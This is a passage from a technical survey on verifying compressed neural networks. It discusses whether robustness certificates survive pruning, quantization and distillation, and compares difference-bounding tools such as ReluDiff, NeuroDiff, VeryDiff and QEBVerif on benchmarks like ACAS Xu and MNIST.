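In a follow-up, *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, Han and Kim (2025) choose to graft neurons whose wide ranges most influence the next layer. Both grafting papers run a complete verifier on 1,000 test images, with five minutes per image, so the certificates in the following table are proofs, subject to the usual caveats about rounding. The allowed change is 0.1 for MNIST and two colour levels out of 255 for CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the share of images before and after pruning or grafting.

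| Experiment | Accuracy | Withstood attacks | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Chen and colleagues, CIFAR-10, certified training | 54.1% → 62.2% | Not reported | 43.0% → 51.2% |
| Li, Chen and colleagues, CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 82.4% → 56.9% | 68.6% → 49.6% | 1.5% → 26.0% |
| Chen and colleagues, MNIST | 99.3% → 98.7% | 97.1% → 92.7% | 0.1% → 82.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 84.9% → 62.2% | 68.1% → 47.7% | 1.3% → 39.1% |
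| Chen and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 80.0% → 74.1% | 62.2% → 58.8% | 37.4% → 50.4% |
| Han and Kim, CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 86.8% → 74.3% | 74.0% → 58.3% | 1.5% → 46.2% |

The largest gains don't show that the networks became more robust. The true share of robust images lies between the share that a verifier certified and the share that withstood attacks. For Chen and colleagues' 7-layer network, that share was roughly between 1% and 68% before grafting and between 39% and 48% after. The verifier certified far more images after grafting, but the grafted network was less accurate and may also have been less robust.

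Most of the benefit seems to come from removing undecided neurons rather than from the lines that replace them. On the 4-layer network, setting the chosen neurons to zero raised certified accuracy from 37.4% to 48.4%, and replacing them with trained lines instead added only two more percentage points.

Han and Kim's choice of neurons did better than the earlier choice on CIFAR-10 but worse on MNIST. On the 4-layer CIFAR-10 network, it reached 51.6% after 39 minutes of training, compared with 58.3% after 184 minutes for the best certified training they tested.

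Engineers who plan to prune a network can also train it with pruning in mind, using a method such as CACTUS. In the tests in *Compression Aware Certified Training*, CACTUS had lower certified accuracy than an ordinary certified network when neither was pruned. With 50% or 70% of the weights removed, CACTUS had the highest certified accuracy in all but one comparison.

The certificates in He and Chen (2026), *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization*, are statistical estimates. They cover realistic changes to a photograph, such as a broader smile. An image counts as certified if sampling indicates that at most one in a thousand images changed in this way would be misclassified, so a certified image can still have counterexamples.

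He and Chen removed half the weights of a face classifier and retrained it. Removing the smallest weights hardly changed accuracy (83.0% to 82.5%) but reduced the certified share of 100 test images from 66% to 54%. Their method, which chooses weights so that small changes in the choice have little effect on the predictions, raised the certified share to 74% but lowered accuracy to 79.1%.

### More certificates, or the same ones?

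Totals can hide lost certificates, as they did when Giacobbe and colleagues quantized a network. The studies of pruning and grafting above report only totals, so a rise from 43% to 51% doesn't show how many of the original certificates were still true. The link to the original network is especially weak in the experiments of Li, Chen and colleagues, who reset the weights and retrained after each cut, so the pruned network shares only its starting weights and part of its structure with the network they certified first.

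For a collision-avoidance policy, it matters which certificates are lost. If pruning breaks φ₃, which covers an intruder straight ahead, new certificates for other encounters don't make up for it. *MUC-G4* (2025) comes closer to testing which certificates survive, because it reuses the original network's proofs to verify pruned and quantized versions of ACAS Xu and MNIST networks. It reports that a high proportion of the proofs remain valid, but its method has to check each one against the compressed network.

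## Does a student network inherit its teacher's certificate?

As the distilled toy policy showed, none of a teacher's proof applies to its student, because the student has new weights and often a different architecture. The transfer rule can still extend the teacher's certificate to the student, but it requires a proved bound on how far the two networks' outputs differ, which training doesn't provide.

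### A small average error can hide an unsafe action

In the standard method, a training program shows both networks the same examples and adjusts the student to reduce

(1 − α) × (distance from the correct labels) + α × (distance from the teacher's outputs)

where α sets how much the teacher counts. The program reduces the average of this quantity over the training examples. A certificate has to hold for every input in a region, including the ones that contribute almost nothing to an average.

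Take a student that copies the toy policy f exactly but has three extra neurons:

g(x) = f(x) + 800·max(0, x − 0.100) − 1600·max(0, x − 0.101) + 800·max(0, x − 0.102)

The extra terms cancel everywhere except between 0.100 and 0.102, where they form a spike 0.8 high. Over the range from 0 to 1, the student's average error is 0.0008. But at x = 0.101, with the car ahead very close, the original's throttle is 0.16 and the student's is 0.96, above the limit of 0.7. A test on 1,000 random inputs would miss the spike about one time in seven.

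The one-neuron student from the first section meets both limits, even though its average error of 0.049 is about sixty times the other student's. Picking the student with the lower average error would therefore mean picking the unsafe one.

### How closely students follow robust teachers

Real students also disagree with their teachers on inputs that ordinary tests miss. In *Faithful Knowledge Distillation* (2023), Lamb, Brunel and colleagues trained robust teachers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and distilled them into students 38% to 53% smaller. In one example, both networks recognized a handwritten 3. After a change of at most 0.1 to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, the teacher still classified the image as a 3, but the student classified it as an 8.

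Lamb and colleagues then searched for such disagreements around the test images. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.2, they found no disagreement between the ordinary student and its teacher for 68.7% of images. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 colour levels out of 255, they found none for 42%. The true percentages may be lower, because a search can miss disagreements.

Their remedy, faithful distillation, searches at each training step for the altered image on which the two networks' outputs differ most, then trains the student to match the teacher on that image. This raised the two figures to 91.1% and 71%.

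They also proved limits on the gap between the two networks' confidences, which run from 0 to 1. The table gives these limits, averaged over the MNIST test images, next to the largest gaps an attack found.

| Allowed change per pixel | Ordinary student: found | Ordinary student: proved limit | Faithful student: found | Faithful student: proved limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.060 | 0.179 | 0.041 | 0.094 |
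| 0.10 | 0.106 | 0.731 | 0.061 | 0.248 |
| 0.15 | 0.172 | 0.974 | 0.086 | 0.588 |
| 0.20 | 0.258 | 0.999 | 0.118 | 0.884 |

Such a limit can serve as τ in the transfer rule. For an image with a limit of 0.094, the student inherits the certificate if someone has proved that the teacher's top class always leads by more than 0.188 in confidence. No class can lead by more than 1, so no certificate transfers when the limit is 0.5 or more. The ordinary student's average limit exceeded 0.5 at a change of 0.10, and the faithful student's did at 0.15. On CIFAR-10, even the faithful student's average limit was 0.47 at 4 colour levels and 0.86 at 8.

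Much of this comes from looseness in the calculation, which bounds each network separately and then compares the highest confidence one could give a class with the lowest the other could give it. If the confidence in some class can range from 0.6 to 0.9 in both networks, the calculated limit on their difference is at least 0.3, even if the networks are identical. A tighter calculation has to account for both networks receiving the same input.

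### Students with certificates their teachers lack

A student can also be easier to certify than its teacher. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) starts with teachers that withstand attacks well but that verifiers can rarely certify. It uses certified training for the students and adds a penalty that keeps the student's last hidden layer close to the teacher's values for the unaltered image across that image's whole neighbourhood.

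Each cell in the table gives the teacher's result and then the student's. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The certified accuracy covers only the first 500 test images, so it can exceed the share of images that withstood attacks.

| Data and allowed change | Accuracy | Withstood attacks | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | 88.2% → 81.6% | 73.3% → 70.7% | 1.2% → 64.4% |
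| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 78.2% → 55.1% | 41.6% → 36.8% | 0.0% → 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 level | 47.2% → 43.8% | 34.2% → 32.3% | 17.4% → 32.6% |

In the first row, the teacher had certificates for six of the 500 images and the student had them for 322, so the student can't have inherited them. Nearly all of them come from the certified training. On the full test set, the same training gave an average certified accuracy of 63.5% and an ordinary accuracy of 79.8% without a teacher, compared with 64.4% and 81.6% with one. The teacher added about one percentage point of certified accuracy and nearly two of ordinary accuracy.

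The teacher and student had the same architecture in these experiments, so distillation did not compress the network. De Palma suggests trying larger teachers, which would show whether a student smaller than its teacher benefits as much.

Distillation can also help with the probabilistic certificates of randomized smoothing. Vaishnavi and colleagues studied this kind of transfer in 2022, and De Palma cites work on it. The student still needs its own certificate, because its certified radius is computed from its own predictions on noisy copies of the input.

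### Students also copy mistakes

Ordinary distillation may pass on a teacher's errors more strongly than its correct answers. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained more than 4,000 models on images, sound and text. They compared the students with two kinds of control. One started from the same weights as the teacher and learned from the labels alone, with the data in a different order. The other learned from a fake teacher that gave every class the same probability. They measured how much more often the students agreed with the teacher than the best control did.

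In one TinyImageNet experiment, with α at 0.9, distillation raised the students' agreement with the teacher's wrong answers by about 12 percentage points, far more than with its right answers. The students' accuracy didn't depend on what the teacher had learned. The best accuracy, 65.7%, came from a control with the fake teacher, while the distilled students reached at most 64.4%. In a text experiment, the researchers planted a specific error in the teacher, and distillation copied it into the student.

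The imbalance is partly arithmetic. A well-trained control is usually right where the teacher is right, so agreement on those answers has little room to grow. There is much more room when the teacher is wrong, because a control could give any of 199 other answers. The effect also varied, and agreement on wrong answers rose by only about 0.2 points with a teacher that fitted its training data almost perfectly.

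Most of these students had the same architecture as their teachers. Mason-Williams and colleagues also found the pattern in smaller students, and it could strengthen as the student's capacity grew, so very small students may copy fewer errors. When a certified policy is distilled, the teacher's known counterexamples are good first tests for the student, because distillation may well have preserved those failures.

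### Distilling a network to make it provable

A student usually needs its own proof, so an engineer can design the student to be easy to verify. *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (Shriver, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduces a tool for this called R4V. The engineer lists the layers to remove or shrink, and R4V builds the smaller network and trains it to imitate the original.

They tried it on DAVE-2, a network that turns camera images into steering angles. Each of ten properties required the steering angle for a test image to stay within 10 degrees of the recorded angle when any pixel changed by up to 2 levels. The table shows some of the students they tried, with error measured as the mean squared difference from the original network's steering.

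| Layers removed | Neurons | Error | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original) | 82,669 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| Two convolutional | 77,933 | 0.005 | 6 of 10 |
| Two fully connected | 81,405 | 0.003 | 10 of 10, in just under 3 hours each |
| Four convolutional | 56,621 | 0.008 | 10 of 10, in under 3 hours each |
| All but one computing layer | 11 | 0.062 | 10 of 10, in seconds |

Removing 1,264 neurons from the fully connected layers made every property provable, but removing 4,736 from the convolutional layers left four properties undecided. The number of neurons is therefore a poor predictor of how hard a proof will be.

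The 11-neuron student shows the risk of optimizing for provability. It has all ten certificates, but its error relative to the original network is almost eight times the original's own error on the recorded steering angles. A certified student therefore needs a separate check that it still drives well.

All these proofs apply only to the student. Shriver and colleagues state that their method doesn't guarantee that the student is equivalent to the original network, and the ten properties remain undecided for the original.

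Distilling a network for verification can also change the region the certificate covers. DroNet, a drone controller with about 475,000 neurons, takes 200-by-200-pixel images. To get any result within a day from a verifier called Planet, Shriver and colleagues removed layers and cut the input to 10 by 10 pixels. Planet then settled three properties. Those results apply to 10-by-10 images, so a drone that relied on them would have to shrink its camera images in the same way.

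When a network controls a system over many steps, its steepness as well as its size affects how hard it is to verify. Verifiers for such systems often replace the network with polynomials and bound the approximation error. A steep network needs more pieces or more complicated polynomials, which take longer to analyze. Fan and colleagues therefore introduced verification-aware distillation in 2019, which simultaneously reduces the student's error and its Lipschitz constant, the limit on its steepness.

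In the method described in *Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, 2023), the program computes at each step the directions in which the error and the network's steepness fall fastest. If the two directions are compatible, it moves the weights in the direction halfway between them. If they conflict, it follows the error's direction, minus the part that would make the network steeper. For example, suppose the error falls fastest in the direction (1, 0) and the steepness in the direction (−1, 1). The program moves the weights along (0.5, 0.5), which still reduces the error and, for a small step, leaves the steepness unchanged.

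*Cocktail* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reduces the steepness less directly. It first combines several existing controllers, with weights that depend on the system's state. Existing tools couldn't verify this combination, so it had no certificate to pass on. *Cocktail* then distils the combination into one network. On randomly chosen training steps, it alters the input to increase the student's error and still trains the student to match the teacher's action. A penalty on large network weights also keeps the student from becoming steep.

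On a simulated oscillator, this lowered the student's Lipschitz bound to 7.6, from 20.5 with plain distillation. The verifier then took about 32 minutes to compute an invariant set (a set of states that the controlled system never leaves once inside), compared with about 11 hours for the plain student. On a second system, the analysis of the plain student crashed after 12 steps, while the student with the lower Lipschitz bound passed a 15-step safety check within minutes.

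The proof of the invariant set applies to the student itself and covers every starting state in the set and every disturbance within the assumed limits. The evidence about attacks on the controller's measurements is weaker because it comes from simulation. Wang and colleagues simulated the oscillator from 500 random starting states, and the student stayed safe in 98.8% of cases, compared with 95.2% for the plain student. They relied on simulation because the verifier's error bounds were too loose to settle the question in a reasonable time.

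### Verifying a tree in place of a network

Some researchers instead verify a small model and use the result as evidence about the large network it imitates. The small model is often a decision tree, which compares one quantity at a time with a threshold until it reaches an action. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, extracts such trees from neural policies. A proof about the tree is enough if the tree replaces the network, but if the network stays in control, an engineer also has to account for every state in which the two choose different actions.

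Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, tried to do this for teams of drones. In a simulation, the drones moved on a 20-by-20 grid, exchanged messages and captured three targets. For teams of five, the distilled decision trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of held-out cases. Farooq and Iqbal translated the trees into a probabilistic model and analyzed it with PRISM, a program that computes the probability of events in such models. The model had a 0.3% probability of collision, below the 1% limit, and met the four other safety limits.

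To carry the result over to the networks, they derived a worst-case bound:

collision probability with the networks ≤ collision probability with the trees + H · ε

H is the number of steps in a mission, and ε is the share of decisions on which the tree and the network differ. The bound is calculated as if a disagreement at any step led to a collision. With H = 200 and ε = 0.021, it comes to about 4.2. Since a probability can't exceed 1 anyway, this puts no limit on the probability of a collision.

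To keep the networks under the 1% limit, ε would have to be at most 0.007 / 200 = 0.000035, or one disagreement in about 28,600 decisions. Farooq and Iqbal measured agreement on 20,000 decisions, so even perfect agreement would not have established a rate that low.

They relied on simulation instead. Drones controlled by the networks collided in 0.2% of 10,000 missions, and the three safety-related figures they compared differed from the trees' by at most 0.6 percentage points. The networks and trees also disagreed mostly where it was fairly harmless, with only 7% of disagreements occurring when another drone was within two cells. This is good evidence for missions that begin from random positions. They note that clustered or deliberately awkward starting positions could give different results.

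The result for the trees isn't a strict proof either. PRISM analyzed two drones at a time, and Farooq and Iqbal estimated the behaviour of the others from 1,000 simulated missions. For seven drones, adding up the probabilities for the pairs gave a collision probability of 0.41%. Estimation errors could add up to 1.68 percentage points by their worst-case figure, which would bring the total to 2.09%. That is more than twice the 1% limit, although they concluded that the total would stay well below it. The guarantee therefore covers an abstraction of the drone team, and its link to the real networks is statistical.

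### Verifying a learned model of the world

A policy's safety also depends on how its environment responds, and often nobody has an exact model of that. Delgrange and others have worked on distilling a policy together with a world model, a simplified description of the environment learned from experience. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes how this approach could provide guarantees. A verifier would check the policy inside the world model, and the certificate would include both the result and a measure of how closely the world model matches the real environment. The proof would apply to the world model, so its reliability for the real environment would depend on how close that match is.

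Delgrange notes that current ways of measuring the match often assume that the policy's experience stays the same or already covers every state. His example is a warehouse delivery robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor and whose world model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe. Forklifts use the shortcut, but none appear in the training data. Like the toy student, which was wrong at 0.101, the model can be accurate on average but wrong about the shortcut. He proposes that the verifier mark such routes as uncertified until the robot has collected more data.

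### Adding a statistical allowance for the teacher

Geng and colleagues give a guarantee about the teacher with a stated confidence level. Their teachers control simple systems, such as a car that has to climb a hill, from camera images. Verifying these teachers directly is impractical because nobody can describe exactly which images the camera could produce. The students receive position and speed as numbers instead, so a verifier can compute every state the system could reach under their control.

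The method then measures how far the teacher's paths diverge from the student's. It runs both from 60 random starting states in a small region and records the largest gap between each pair of paths. For 95% confidence, it takes the 58th smallest of the 60 gaps, because (60 + 1) × 0.95 = 57.95, which rounds up to 58. It then widens the student's set of reachable states by that amount.

Suppose the student's car always ends between positions 0.50 and 0.58, and the goal is to pass 0.45. If the 58th gap is 0.03, widening the range by that much on each side gives 0.47 to 0.61, and the teacher passes the check. If the gap is 0.06, the widened range starts at 0.44, short of the goal, and the check fails.

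Geng and colleagues also tested a version that compares the two controllers' actions instead of their paths. It widens the range of possible actions at every step, so the uncertainty accumulates. For several students per system, the table shows how much of the truly safe starting area each version verified and how often its "safe" verdicts were correct. Geng and colleagues used simulation to determine which areas were truly safe.

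| System | Safe area verified: paths | Safe area verified: actions | "Safe" verdicts correct: paths | "Safe" verdicts correct: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 79.4% | 40.5% | 99.9% | 99.97% |
| Car on a hill | 72.1% | 26.6% | 97.9% | 100% |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 74.5% | 72.4% | 100% | 100% |

According to the theorem, the widened set contains all the teacher's paths from the region with 95% probability. But the sampling argument supports only the weaker claim that the set has a 95% probability of containing the path from one new starting state drawn at random. If the teacher went badly wrong from 1% of starting states, 60 samples would include none of those states more than half the time. The method would then probably miss the problem, and the region would still contain unsafe starting states.

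The confidence level also depends on drawing the test states in the same way as the states the system will meet in use. A higher confidence level requires more runs. At 99%, the rule would use the 61st gap, but there are only 60, so the allowance is infinite. Each region needs at least 99 runs for 99% confidence and 999 for 99.9%, and no finite number is enough for 100%.

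## Can the difference between the two networks be bounded?

A bound on the difference between two networks can extend a certificate from one to the other only if the bound is small compared with the certificate's margin. Bounds computed from the sizes of the weights, or by analysing each network separately, are usually far too high. Several programs compute much lower bounds for compressed networks by using the fact that the original and compressed networks receive the same input and most of their corresponding weights are nearly equal.

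### Why separate analysis fails

Suppose f(x) = x and g(x) = 0.9x, with x between 0 and 1. Interval analysis puts f in [0, 1] and g in [0, 0.9]. Subtracting these intervals pairs the lowest value of f with the highest value of g, and the highest of f with the lowest of g, which puts f − g in [−0.9, 1]. But neither pairing can occur, because each function is 0 only at x = 0, where the other is 0 too. Subtracting the formulas before computing any interval gives 0.1x, which lies in [0, 0.1], so the difference bound τ drops from 1 to 0.1.

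Splitting the region tightens the separate analysis's upper bound only slowly. With n equal pieces, the bound is 0.1 + 0.9/n, so it takes 90 pieces to reach 0.11. For a network with five inputs, cutting each input's range into 90 pieces would produce about 5.9 billion boxes.

Paulsen and colleagues tested two standard verifiers, ReluVal and DeepPoly, on a problem that should have been easy. They joined a network and an identical copy into one larger network that computes the difference between their outputs, then tried to prove that the difference is almost zero. ReluVal timed out after several hours, and DeepPoly can't find the proof no matter how long it runs. Both verifiers track formulas as well as intervals, but they have to approximate whenever a ReLU might be on or off, and this approximation loses the relationship between the two copies. For example, when x is between −1 and 1, max(0,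 2.1x) lies in [0, 2.1] and max(0, 2x) lies in [0, 2]. Subtracting these intervals gives [−2, 2.1], although the two functions never differ by more than 0.1.

### Following the difference through the layers

ReluDiff, the program that Paulsen and colleagues wrote, pairs each neuron with its counterpart and bounds the difference between them at every layer. Let h be a neuron's value in the original network and w the weight on one of its outgoing connections, and let h′ and w′ be the same quantities in the derived network. The contributions to the next layer differ by

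w′h′ − wh = w′(h′ − h) + (w′ − w)h

The term w′(h′ − h) carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and (w′ − w)h adds the difference caused by the changed weight. ReluDiff sums both terms over all incoming connections. For two identical networks, both terms are zero at every layer, so the program passes the copy test in less than a second.

The ReLU comes next, and it can shrink a difference but never enlarge it or reverse its sign. If both neurons are always on, the difference is unchanged, and if both are always off, it becomes zero. If only one is on, the difference is that neuron's value, with the appropriate sign. When both might be on or off, the bounds on the input difference still limit the output difference. For instance, if the derived neuron's input is higher by 0.1 to 0.4, its output is higher by 0 to 0.4. ReluDiff has a rule for each of the nine combinations of neuron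 states.

Suppose we round the toy policy's weights to quarters and its constants to sixteenths, as before, but let the device do the rest of the calculation exactly:

h₁′ = max(0, 1.25x − 0.1875)
h₂′ = max(0, 0.5 − x)
y′ = 0.75h₁′ + 0.5h₂′

Rounding has raised the first neuron's input by 0.05x + 0.0125, which is between 0.0125 and 0.0625. After the ReLU, the rise is between 0 and 0.0625. The second neuron hasn't changed. With h₁ in [0, 1] and h₂ in [0, 0.5], the throttle changes by

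y′ − y = 0.75(h₁′ − h₁) + 0.1h₁ + 0.1h₂, which lies in [0, 0.197]

Analyzing the two networks separately would bound their difference to [−0.85, 1.05]. The tracked bound shows that rounding the weights can only raise the throttle, so the certificate that the throttle never falls below 0.1 also holds for the rounded network. The upper limit of 0.7 fails because, at x = 1, rounding raises the throttle by 0.147, almost three times the margin, to 0.797.

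If the bound is too high, ReluDiff tests some sample inputs for a counterexample, then splits the region and starts again on each part. It uses the slopes of the two networks to estimate which input variable most influences the difference, and splits the region along that variable. An ordinary verifier would choose the variable that most influences the output, but that variable may affect both networks almost identically.

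Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 49 networks whose weights they had truncated from 32-bit to 16-bit floating point. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 difference bounds, with a limit of 30 minutes for each, while ReluVal proved 413 and DeepPoly fewer. For ACAS Xu, the tools had to prove that a score changed by less than 0.05, on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5. In the region of property φ₃, ReluDiff proved this for all 42 networks in about three minutes total, while ReluVal proved it for 24 and took more than ten hours. For property φ₄, ReluDiff checked 66,000 pieces of the region and ReluVal checked more than 66 million.

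Truncating weights to 16 bits is very mild compression, though, and the method still often failed on larger networks. On an MNIST classifier with four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, it proved only 22 of 100 bounds when every pixel could change by three grey levels. The tests also bounded only one score per query. A certificate about which advisory the network chooses also needs bounds on the competing scores. If those bounds were also 0.05, the margin would have to exceed 0.1, a tenth of the scale.

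### Keeping formulas instead of numbers

ReluDiff falls back on plain numbers whenever a neuron might be on or off. Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NEURODIFF*, replaced these numbers with sloping lines that still depend on the input. In the toy policy, h₁ never exceeds x, h₂ never exceeds 0.5 − 0.5x, and the rise in the first neuron never exceeds 0.05x + 0.0125. Putting these into the formula for the throttle gives

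y′ − y ≤ 0.75(0.05x + 0.0125) + 0.1x + 0.1(0.5 − 0.5x) ≈ 0.0875x + 0.059

This is at most 0.147, which is the true maximum. The earlier bound of 0.197 was too high because it combined the largest h₁, at x = 1, with the largest h₂, at x = 0.

NeuroDiff also represents some of the uncertain differences as variables and keeps track of them through later layers. Suppose a difference d, somewhere between −0.2 and 0.2, reaches the output along two paths, as 2d and as −1.5d. If the program bounds the two terms separately, the total could be as large as 0.7 in either direction. If it keeps d as a variable, the terms combine to 0.5d, which is at most 0.1 in either direction. Each variable adds computation, so NeuroDiff uses a limited number and assigns them to the earliest layers, where an error has the most layers left to grow through.

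Paulsen and Wang show the effect of each step on a small network with two inputs, whose weights they rounded to whole numbers.

| Method | Proved range of the difference |
|---|---|
| Separate analysis | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| Sloping bounds | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| Sloping bounds and named differences | −1.65 to 1.18 |

These changes made it possible to prove much tighter bounds. When Paulsen and Wang lowered the limit on the difference for ACAS Xu from 0.05 to 0.01, NeuroDiff proved the new limit over the region of φ₃ for all 42 networks in 14 seconds. An upgraded ReluDiff proved it for 35 and took almost four hours.

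The two techniques tighten the bound much more together than separately. On the large MNIST classifier, with changes of up to eight grey levels, one pass of the upgraded ReluDiff gave an average bound of 3.80. Named differences alone lowered it only to 3.77 and sloping bounds alone to 2.39, but the combination lowered it to 1.30. This is probably because, without sloping bounds, the method replaces the names with plain numbers at the next uncertain neuron, before any terms can cancel.

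Teuber and colleagues went further with VeryDiff, a program that represents neurons' values as zonotopes, in which each value is a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. In the opening example, x is 0.5 + 0.5e, where e is the unknown, so g is 0.45 + 0.45e and the difference is 0.05 + 0.05e, which again lies in [0, 0.1]. VeryDiff carries one zonotope for the original network, one for the derived network and one for the difference. A ReLU that might be on or off usually adds a new unknown for the approximation error. The same unknowns carry through to later layers, where they can cancel, as NeuroDiff's named differences do. The calculation is mostly matrix multiplication, which computers do quickly.

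Teuber and colleagues tested VeryDiff on pruned networks, some retrained after pruning. They compared it with NeuroDiff and α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier. Each speed-up is the median over the queries that both VeryDiff and the other tool settled.

| Networks and rival program | Bounds VeryDiff proved | Bounds the rival proved | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, α,β-CROWN | 150 | 121 | 15 |
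| MNIST, α,β-CROWN | 352 | 175 | 517 |
| ACAS Xu, NeuroDiff | 169 | 121 | 43 |
| MNIST, NeuroDiff | 457 | 410 | 4.5 |

The figure of 517 may be exaggerated, because α,β-CROWN spent 80% of its time on one step that refines its bounds. α,β-CROWN also found more counterexamples on MNIST, 110 against VeryDiff's 62. An engineer with a newly pruned network would therefore do better to search for counterexamples with a general verifier such as α,β-CROWN first, then use VeryDiff for the proof.

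All of these programs depend on the two networks being similar. Teuber and colleagues note that the advantage may shrink as the weights move further apart. The networks must also have the same number of layers, which rules out many distilled students. Even a student with the right number of layers is a poor candidate if it was trained from fresh weights, because its neurons don't correspond to neurons in the teacher, and the differences between their values are as large as the values themselves.

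### What counts as equivalent

Researchers use the word "equivalent" for several properties of a pair of networks. Teuber and colleagues study three of them.

| Property | What has to be true for every input in the region |
|---|---|
| ε-equivalence | The outputs of the two networks differ by less than ε |
| Top-1 equivalence | Both networks give the highest score to the same class |
| δ-top-1 equivalence | If the original network has a confidence of at least δ in a class, the derived network gives that class the highest score |

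ε-equivalence is a difference bound under another name, provided that we measure the distance between outputs by the largest difference in any single score. In δ-top-1 equivalence, which Teuber and colleagues introduced, δ is at least one half, so at most one class can normally qualify.

For ReLU networks, deciding ε-equivalence is coNP-complete, so deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Teuber and colleagues credit this result to the 2021 paper *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*. The problem is at least as hard as verifying a single network, because if one of the two networks always outputs zero, a bound on the difference is a bound on the other network's output. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is in NP because anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running both networks on it.

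Teuber and colleagues proved that top-1 equivalence is coNP-complete too. They showed that δ-top-1 equivalence is at least as hard, but the usual argument that it is no harder fails because the softmax function contains exponentials. The speed-ups of ReluDiff and its successors therefore come from the similarity of the networks people compare in practice, and these programs will always be slow on some pairs.

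Tracking the difference made ε-equivalence and δ-top-1 equivalence faster to prove, but it slowed down proofs of top-1 equivalence, which must hold even where two scores tie. If compression can reduce one class's lead over another by up to 0.2, the compressed network may choose a different class where the original scores tie. With a confidence of 0.9, however, the original lead is at least 2.2, so at least 2.0 remains after compression. Teuber and colleagues argue that this limitation applies to any method that tracks differences, whatever shapes it uses for its bounds.

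The guaranteed lead is a slightly loose approximation of confidence when there are more than two classes. With five classes, a network whose top score leads each of the others by 2.2 may have a confidence of only 0.69. VeryDiff therefore also checks some inputs that the definition excludes. Its proofs remain sound, but it may fail to prove a property that holds.

The confidence-based property was tested on networks that classify jets of particles at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where engineers want pruned networks because decisions must be very fast. The regions were boxes covering a large part of the usual range of inputs, rather than small neighbourhoods of single examples. VeryDiff proved 77 queries and α,β-CROWN proved 18. On the queries that both settled, VeryDiff was typically over 300 times faster.

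Some of these proofs mean very little in practice. For three networks, both programs reached a threshold of δ = 0.9999999, so the guarantee covers only inputs on which the original network is almost certain. If the original network's confidence never reaches δ in the region, the property holds automatically and guarantees nothing. Such a certificate is hard to judge without an estimate of how often the original network's confidence exceeds δ on realistic inputs.

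### When the chip also rounds the neurons' values

The toy calculation above rounded only the weights and showed that the throttle could only rise. But the 4-bit chip from the first section outputs a throttle of 0 at x = 0.25, where the original gives 0.165, because the chip also rounds down the value of every neuron by up to 3/16. Allowing for this rounding at both neurons and at the output widens the bound from [0, 0.197] to [−0.41, 0.197]. The certificate for the lower limit then no longer carries over, which is correct because the chip violates that limit.

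ReluDiff does not allow for rounding of the neurons' values. Zhang and colleagues give a small 4-bit example in which rounding only the weights produces a largest error of 0.044, and rounding the neurons' values as well raises it to 0.067. Their program, QEBVerif, handles both kinds of rounding in two stages.

It begins by following the difference through the layers with the same rule as ReluDiff. Because it models rounding to the nearest value, it also adds half a rounding step in each direction at every hidden neuron. The original network's neurons are ReLUs, but the quantized network's are clamps, which also have an upper limit, so the number of combinations rises from nine to 18. One version of this stage uses plain intervals, while another keeps formulas, which is slower but usually gives tighter bounds.

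If the resulting bound is too wide, QEBVerif moves on to an exact method. It encodes both networks in one mixed-integer linear program, gives them the same input and requires their outputs to differ by at least the proposed limit. It also adds the first-stage bounds for every hidden neuron, which make the program longer but help the solver a great deal on hard queries. Given enough time, the solver either finds a counterexample or proves the limit, subject to the earlier caveat about solvers that compute in floating point.

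Zhang and colleagues tested QEBVerif on ACAS Xu and MNIST networks with 310 to 4,890 neurons, quantized to 4 to 10 bits. Tracking the difference between the two networks directly proved many more bounds than computing each network's intervals separately and subtracting them, and the integer program settled many of the remaining cases. But QEBVerif bounds the difference only for the score of the class that the original network predicts. To carry over a certificate about the predicted class, an engineer would need to run the same check for every other class.

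Debbas and colleagues later applied zonotopes to the same problem. Their method encloses the staircase of a rounded and clamped neuron in one sloping strip. This adds one unknown per neuron, whereas treating rounding and clamping separately would add two. A more precise version also constrains the output to lie between the lowest and highest reachable steps, then solves linear programs to find the extremes.

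The table compares both versions with the formula-keeping version of QEBVerif's first stage on ten ACAS Xu networks. Each interval is proved to contain the change in a score for every input within a given distance of one encounter. The table gives the average width of these intervals over 6, 8 and 10 bits.

| Distance | Plain zonotopes | With the extra constraints | QEBVerif, first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
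| 0.012 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 0.023 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 0.051 | 175 | 112 | 74 |
| 0.074 | 512 | 327 | 194 |
| 0.102 | 1,108 | 706 | 435 |

At the two smallest distances, the constrained zonotope method gave bounds about 70 to 85% narrower than QEBVerif's and took 65 to 80% less time. At distances of 0.051 and above, QEBVerif's bounds were narrower. The constrained zonotope method's advantage at small distances also depended heavily on the number of bits. At a distance of 0.023, its bounds for 6-bit networks had an average width of 5.1, compared with 34.3 for QEBVerif, but for 10-bit networks its average width was 3.7, compared with 2.8 for QEBVerif.

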